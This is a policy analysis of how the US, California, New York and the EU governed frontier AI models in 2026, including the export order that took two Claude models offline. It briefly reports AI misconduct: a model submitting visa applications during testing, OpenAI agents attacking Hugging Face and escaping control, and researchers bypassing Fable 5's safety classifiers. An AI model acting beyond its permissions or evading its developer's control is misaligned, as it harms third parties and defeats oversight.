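A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official told The Information that the move was planned because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

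The White House did not specifically answer the Associated Press's questions about CAISSI. It instead issued a statement pointing to Trump's new task force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science and technology advisers.

Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass an American company. Supporters of the change think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and access to the White House might give the testers some of the authority they lack. But the arrangement would be easier to trust if CAISI still published its results, because outsiders could then notice if its findings began to change with the administration's wishes.

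### The task force and the incident mandate

The task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, dates from 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) points out that Trump did not say what powers it would have.

On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form during testing. The department processed none of them. The next day, the task force told Axios that companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models, and called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported the story in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Aydogan (2026) notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident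 reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the statement included no penalty or means of enforcement.

A company might comply anyway to avoid angering an administration that controls its export licences and buys its products. But this fear is a poor substitute for a rule, because its effect depends on each company's relations with the White House, and because without a clear definition of an incident each company can decide what to report.

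### The FTC's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has clearer legal powers. It enforces consumer protection law and can compel companies to produce documents and testimony. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, on the day Anthropic was pitching its planned stock market listing to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and lead it to change how it designs its models.

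The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which could give voluntary promises some legal weight. If a company tells customers that an independent auditor checks its models, and no auditor does, the FTC could argue that it deceived them. The accord might therefore bind its signatories a little more than its text suggests. But companies can reduce this risk by promising less or describing their safeguards more vaguely.

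Consumer law is also poorly suited to preventing catastrophes, because it generally applies after a company has misled or harmed someone and doesn't give the FTC a routine way to inspect models before release. The agency's independence is in some doubt too. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that the FTC's chairman helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. He is therefore helping to negotiate voluntary commitments with companies that his agency is investigating.

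### How the federal record measures up

Biden's order is a useful baseline for judging the present system on the eight criteria, though it was itself modest.

| Criterion | Under Executive Order 14110 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | CBRN misuse, cyberattack and loss of control | Cyberattack in the June order; a broader range in the accord |
| Legal force | Binding duty to report | Mostly voluntary |
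| Sight before release | Reports on training and test results | Direct access, if the developer agrees |
| Stopping power | None | None in the AI measures themselves; export control law has served instead |
| Independent testers | No outside audit required | Auditors promised; government testers weak and closer to the White House |
| Security of weights | Duty to report protections | No equivalent duty |
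| Incident reporting | No general duty | Declared mandatory, with no stated penalty |
| Durability | Ended with the change of president | Still dependent on the president and the companies |

The federal government has less legal authority over ordinary frontier development than it had in 2024, but it may have better access to the models. A month of hands-on testing can reveal more than a company's written report if the testers are skilled and developers keep taking part. Officials have published too little to show whether either condition is met.

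Federal policy has weakened most clearly on the security of model weights. Biden's order required companies to tell the government how they protected their weights. The June order provides for protecting models that a developer shares with the government, but it doesn't require the developer to protect its own copies. This omission is odd because the administration wants to keep China from getting American AI.

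Officials have used export control law to stop models, but that law has a different purpose and provides no agreed tests for when a model is dangerous enough to stop. Such decisions are harder because the government is also a customer. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), records agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to use their systems on the military's classified networks. These agreements give officials some leverage over the companies, but also a reason to keep access to their best models.

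None of the measures since the repeal would be hard to undo, and a company can leave the accord without breaking the law. A bipartisan draft bill that circulated in early June 2026 would have created a more durable federal framework. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the bill would also have temporarily overridden some state AI laws.

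## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model that the public was already using. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a news analysis from July, calls it the first time government intervention suspended general access to a model. The Commerce Department used export control law to force the withdrawal, ten days after Trump signed the executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing.

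### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers helped test these safeguards before the launch by attacking them for thousands of hours in total. A person close to the company, quoted by Reuters in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, said the government had approved the release.

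Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, raising concern that the model could help attackers find and exploit software flaws. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to the text in *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (News Times, 2026). The restriction covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

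According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had about 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all users worldwide that night. Its older models stayed available.

### How an "is informed" letter works

Export controls usually work through published rules that list the controlled items or the restricted buyers. BIS can instead send one company an "is informed" letter saying that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment usual for new rules, as the legal site Lawfare explains. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth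 of the June 2026 letter unprecedented.

The weights of a model like Fable 5 typically stay on servers in the United States, while users send requests and get answers over the internet. The department treated giving a foreign person this access as an export. Each further use therefore needed a licence, so the letter could apply to a model already in public use. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country.

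The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

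Lawyers found problems with both grounds. BIS had held since 2009 that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests BIS lacked that power. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog says the regulation concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. It also says Anthropic might plausibly have relied on an exception for widely distributed software. Lawfare was more favourable to the government and found the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

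Legion LegalTech, a customer based in the United States with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The department withdrew the order a week later, so the court no longer had an order to cancel.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's answer

Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct, and a senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in dealing with the reported weakness, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials also thought Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company, according to Semafor's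 *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

Anthropic obeyed but called the order a misunderstanding. It said that the letter contained no details of the danger and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It argued that no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect, and that recalling models over findings like this one would therefore stop nearly all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

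Anthropic's later tests supported its case. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If that is right, the order denied Chinese intelligence services an ability that a Chinese company already offered. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government has published nothing to contradict it.

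The best argument for the order, which the export lawyer Loveless sets out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, is that officials should stop access first and settle the technical merits later. On the first evening, officials could hardly have known how far the weakness went, and Fable 5 had all of Mythos 5's abilities behind its safeguards. This argument justifies a suspension of a few days much better than one of eighteen days.

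In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic supported giving the state the power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Hendrix (2026) notes in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* that two days earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties.

### How the models came back

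Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of trusted partners, made up of more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic could also use the model. The letter did not restore access to Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

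Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the models had to stay offline for so long. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests, and after the relaunch some users complained about restrictions on ordinary coding.

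The department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's final letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change". The letter set no criteria for reimposing it and gave the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

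Anthropic separately promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing. These measures could improve safety more than the new classifier does, because they apply to future models and let government testers look for unreported weaknesses. But they depend on Anthropic continuing to cooperate.

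### The restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model faced similar limits without a formal order. Two White House offices asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and Lutnick reportedly phoned its chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against a public launch without approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model on 26 June to about 20 companies that the government had approved.

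OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. In OpenAI's own tests, the model had not crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities, so the government was asking for more caution than OpenAI's safety framework required. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default, arguing that it would keep the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders.

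After further testing by CAISI, OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would release the model to the public two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had approved the release, and a White House official who denied it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". Legally, the official was right. But OpenAI had good reason to take the White House offices' request seriously, because Commerce had forced a competitor's best model offline about two weeks before they made it.

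This case is in some ways more encouraging than Anthropic's, because the restrictions came before the public had the model and gave CAISI time for more tests. But OpenAI and the administration were working out the process as they went along, and nobody published the standards the model had to meet before its wider release.

### Stopping power

The United States had no law for licensing AI models, yet it took one of the world's most capable models offline within hours. Washington can therefore stop an American developer. China can also order companies to withdraw AI services, so this power does not set the two countries apart.

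The order was narrower than the worldwide shutdown suggests. It barred foreign nationals, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. If it had been able to check nationality, Fable 5 could have stayed online for Americans, including any who wanted to use it for crime. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals, in case of further orders. If developers build reliable nationality checks, the next order of this kind may leave a dangerous model available to Americans.

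An order based on foreign access is also poorly suited to preventing loss of control. It could restrict a company's foreign employees, but it wouldn't by itself stop American staff from training a model or running it internally.

The episode also shows how much allied states depend on Washington. Users in Europe lost the models along with everyone else, and American institutions were first to regain access when Mythos 5 was partly restored. Semafor reports that European officials and other allies were frustrated by their dependence on American decisions. Their governments could not restore access to the model, even if their own testers considered it safe.

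### Transparency and independence

The department acted without published criteria and didn't publish the order or its evidence. Much of what outsiders know comes from leaked letters and from Anthropic. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) describes eighteen days of negotiation "outside of public view". Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has called the wider system an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

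On 18 June four House members, two from each party, wrote to ask what standard the department had applied and what it would take to lift the order. They also asked whether the department had judged other models by the same standard, who would decide whether to restore access, and whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily before issuing the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

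A developer that doesn't know the standard can't design a model to meet it. It may also be less willing to report weaknesses to the government if a minor finding could lead to a worldwide shutdown. That would make the government's early access to models less useful.

The case looks weakest on independence. The decision belonged to Lutnick, a political appointee, and CAISI's testers work in his department. Earlier in 2026 the administration had blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that using export controls selectively against a disfavoured company undermines their legitimacy.

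Officials also restricted GPT-5.6, made by Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, which suggests they weren't simply punishing Anthropic. But they only made a request of OpenAI, before launch, whereas they gave Anthropic a binding order after its models were already out. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout, although Anthropic says that model could reproduce the results that led to the order. The public evidence doesn't show whether officials treated the companies differently because of the risks, Anthropic's response to the warning or the earlier quarrel.

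In August a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, ruling that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The ruling shows that an American developer can challenge the government and win, though not that the June export order was also improper. The case took about six months and the June order lasted eighteen days, so a court may offer little protection against a short suspension.

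## California and New York: the binding American laws

The federal government used an export law to stop Claude Fable 5, but the binding American laws written specifically for frontier AI come from the states. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows on 1 January 2027. Both require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents.

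California's first attempt was much stricter. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and placed duties on the operators of large computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He commissioned an expert report, which recommended transparency. A year after the veto, he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53.

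*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind the new law. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The law does much more to support disclosure than checking, and Singer and colleagues conclude that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

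### Which developers SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order. Its heaviest duties apply to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish basic information about new models and report incidents.

The compute threshold may exclude much of the frontier. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above it: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About fifteen more fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. These are outsiders' estimates, and they may miss models whose developers disclose little. OpenAI, at least, has not used the threshold to avoid the law. When a watchdog group accused it of violating SB 53 over a newer model, it replied that it was complying. But Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB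 53, because the law would not cover a dangerous model trained with less compute.

### What developers have to do

Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a risk is catastrophic under the law if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must result from a model helping with CBRN weapons, a model autonomously committing a serious crime, or loss of control.

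The framework must also describe who is responsible for safety inside the company, how the company would respond to an incident and how it protects unreleased model weights, according to Brookings. The company must review the framework every year. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes the results of its catastrophic risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses internally.

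The law doesn't set a standard that these safety practices must meet. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a company could lawfully publish a framework admitting that it does almost nothing about these risks. It could also drop a commitment by publishing a new version. It must give reasons for a major change, but nobody has to accept them. This criticism is correct, but publication still has some value, because a company that promises little has to do so in public, and one that breaks a promise still in its framework breaks the law.

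### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists four kinds of incident:

- tampering with a model that causes serious harm
- a catastrophic risk that actually materialises
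- loss of control that results in injury or major property damage
- a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards

Most of these definitions require harm to have happened already. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights but had not yet harmed anyone with them, the developer would apparently not have to report the theft, even though a warning would be most useful then.

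SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is protected. The final version covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

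The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. A single fine would matter little to a company that stood to gain a great deal from an early release, although a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules might hurt it more.

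### New York's version

The New York legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. It would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed to use much of California's text and keep several of New York's provisions. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026.

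| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | For some employees | None in the act |
| Main state bodies | Office of Emergency Services, attorney general | Department of Financial Services |
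| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional |
| State approval before release | No | No |
| State power to halt a model | No | No |

New York's law is stricter than California's on deadlines and repeat violations but weaker on whistleblowers. The choice of regulator may matter more than these differences. The act gives broad power to write and enforce rules to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers will also have to file disclosures, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The department could use its rulemaking power to demand more detail as models change, without new legislation. It has not yet shown that it can judge a biological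 risk assessment.

### Approval, audits and the power to halt a model

The last three rows of the table show how far legislators retreated. CSIS found that none of the newer state bills it compared contains the shutdown requirement from SB 1047. California and New York both settled for having developers disclose whether they used outside evaluation, rather than requiring it.

Industry groups had opposed compulsory audits. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) argued that audits would impose inflexible costs without improving safety. Audits can become a formality, but without them a regulator has to rely mostly on a company's own account of what happened internally.

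Illinois has since gone further with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, which requires leading developers to have independent auditors check every year that they follow their own frameworks. Unlike the audits in the White House Accord, these are required by statute, but each company still writes the standards it is audited against. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of the industry's heavy lobbying against the bill.

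### The first year of enforcement

California appears to have fined nobody under SB 53 by early December 2026. The first public allegation came in February, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had breached its own safety commitments by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026). Before SB 53, such a dispute would mostly have been about the company's reputation, but the attorney general can now take it to court.

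It is hard to tell how well the reporting system works. Developers publish their frameworks on their own websites, so there is no official register of filings to count. The state has not published how many incident reports it has received, and its first annual summary is not due until 2027.

California said the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. New York's shorter reporting deadline wouldn't help, because it applies only to incidents that developers have to report.

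The definition is the clearest failure of SB 53 so far. The law was meant to give early warning of loss of control, but it did not cover a real case in which agents escaped their developer's control, apparently because they did too little damage. A better rule would cover near misses, as aviation rules do, even if that meant more reports about trivial events.

State officials pursued OpenAI by other means. In August, Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in demanding answers from the company (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation, served a subpoena at the end of September and sued in mid-November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public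 nuisance laws, not SB 53.

If Bonta wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests dangerous models, which no official can do under SB 53. California, like the federal government, would then have had to use a law written for something else. A lawsuit is much slower than an export order, but its advantage is that both sides must present evidence to a court.

Two California proposals are not yet law. By early December, Bonta and a state senator had introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks better, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. California lawmakers also want to put independent safety auditors inside the leading AI companies (PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026)).

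### The federal effort to override state laws

Congress can pre-empt state laws, meaning override them with a federal law. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. Republican lawmakers were trying again by November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of "50 discordant State ones", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law is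 unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law. Conflict with federal law is difficult to argue for frontier safety while Congress has passed no statute on it. SB 53 was still in force eleven months after the order.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a short legislative framework that included pre-emption of existing and future state AI laws. Two drafts since then have offered more in return for pre-emption.

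The first is the House draft bill of June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. It would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

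Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Congress had passed neither draft by early December.

### One national rule or several state ones

There is a good case for a national rule. Developers release the same model in every state, so the strictest large state can in effect set policy for the whole country. National security agencies have classified information and testing skills that a state emergency office lacks. Fifty different definitions of a frontier model or an incident would cost companies money without making their models safer.

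So far, though, the patchwork of frontier laws is small. California and New York use the same thresholds and much of the same text, and a developer that meets New York's shorter deadline also meets California's. The complaint about 50 conflicting laws applies more to AI legislation in general, where states have introduced hundreds of bills on many subjects.

Supporters of state laws argue that states can try out rules while Congress decides. Singer and colleagues think California's experience could provide evidence for federal policy, and the Hugging Face case has already shown that legislators should define incidents more broadly. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally wary of regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

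For catastrophic risk, what replaces the state laws matters more than which level of government writes the rules. The Senate draft could leave the country better protected than SB 53 does, since no state official can block a model. A moratorium on state laws with no federal replacement would remove the main binding safety duties on American frontier developers.

### What the state laws add to the American record

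SB 53 improves on the federal process of June 2026 mainly in its legal force and the risks it covers. The federal process is voluntary and begins with a cyber benchmark, while SB 53 is compulsory and also covers biological weapons and loss of control. SB 53 also creates a statutory duty to report incidents, which the White House has only declared, but it defines incidents too narrowly.

The laws add less on the other criteria. State officials get documents before a release but have no right to test the model. The laws require developers to describe how they protect their weights, but they do not require defences good enough to stop a foreign intelligence service. Independent checking depends on Illinois for now, and stopping a model still requires export law or the courts.

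Because these laws are statutes, they should outlast an executive order unless Congress overrides them. The frameworks they protect are less durable, because a developer can weaken its own framework at any time by publishing a new one.

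## European Union and United Kingdom: legal duties and state testing

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission powers designed for frontier AI models, whereas American officials who want to stop a model have to use laws written for other purposes. The Commission can demand access to a model, require its developer to reduce a risk, and request the model's withdrawal from the European market. It can fine developers that refuse. The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) is among the most experienced government testers in the world, but it tests models by agreement with their developers.

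### Models with "systemic risk"

The AI Act puts some duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, such as keeping technical documentation. Companies have stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as dangers from the most capable models that could spread widely enough to harm public health, safety or fundamental rights across the Union. The Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can apply the stricter duties to an unusually capable model below the threshold.

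The threshold is a tenth of California's, so a cluster of the size named in Biden's executive order could reach it in little more than a day at full speed. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that about eighteen models exceeded it. The lower threshold will cover some models that are no longer near the frontier, but that is a less serious mistake than missing a dangerous one.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. Companies plan their compute in advance, so Brussels can know about a model well before the public does. The developer must also:

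- test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack
- report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules

These duties address the right dangers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists CBRN incidents, loss of control and cyber offence among the risks, alongside manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

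The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, that is $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation.

### The steps in the Code of Practice

A duty to "assess and mitigate" risk could mean almost anything, so independent experts drafted a *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter turns the duty into a procedure:

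1. The developer writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk in advance and explains what it will do at each level. It sends the framework to the AI Office.
2. For each model, it looks for systemic risks. It must always examine CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.
3. It tests the model for these risks and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Independent outside evaluators must test it too, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer can't find anyone qualified.
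4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error. If it isn't, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back.
5. It gives the AI Office a report justifying that decision, normally by the time the model goes on sale.
6. It keeps monitoring the model after release and reports serious incidents.

The code also puts numbers on "undue delay". The clock starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

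| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The rule in the second row fills the gap that California's law leaves on stolen model weights. The rule on outside evaluators also goes further than the laws of California and New York.

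Under the code, as under the American laws, each developer chooses its own risk levels and decides what counts as acceptable. But it must defend those choices to the AI Office, which can demand changes. The developer sends most of the paperwork to the office in confidence and publishes summaries only where they help to reduce systemic risk, so outsiders may learn less about a model from European law than from Californian law.

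The security rules are looser than the chip argument requires. Developers must protect their model weights from insiders and non-state outside attackers, but they decide which other attackers to plan for, so a developer could comply without being able to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

Signing the code is optional. Signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers have to show it another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral were on the first list of signatories in August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the list. The Act still applies to Meta and Chinese companies, but the AI Office has to work harder to find out what they do.

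### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus is the package of amendments behind headlines about Europe "delaying the AI Act" in 2026. It did not change the Act's provisions for general-purpose models, which include the frontier duties, according to the law firm Heuking (2026).

The delay applies to "high-risk" systems, a confusing term for ordinary AI in sensitive uses such as hiring or credit scoring. Most of these rules were due to start in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The rules matter to job applicants and borrowers but have little to do with catastrophic risk.

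The Omnibus, if anything, tightened supervision of frontier companies. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the changes. The office now supervises AI systems built on a model from the same provider, so it can examine a chatbot and its underlying model together.

European statutes are harder to undo than an executive order, but a large majority can loosen one in about eight months. The Commission proposed the package in November 2025, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates its publication to 24 July 2026, nine days before the high-risk rules would have applied. Parliament had passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The same majority could have loosened the frontier rules too, but did not.

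### Enforcement since August 2026

The frontier duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

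The European Commission has started with the milder measures on that list. It says it prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only when those aren't enough. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, dates the first formal requests to 24 August and calls the supervision up to then very cooperative.

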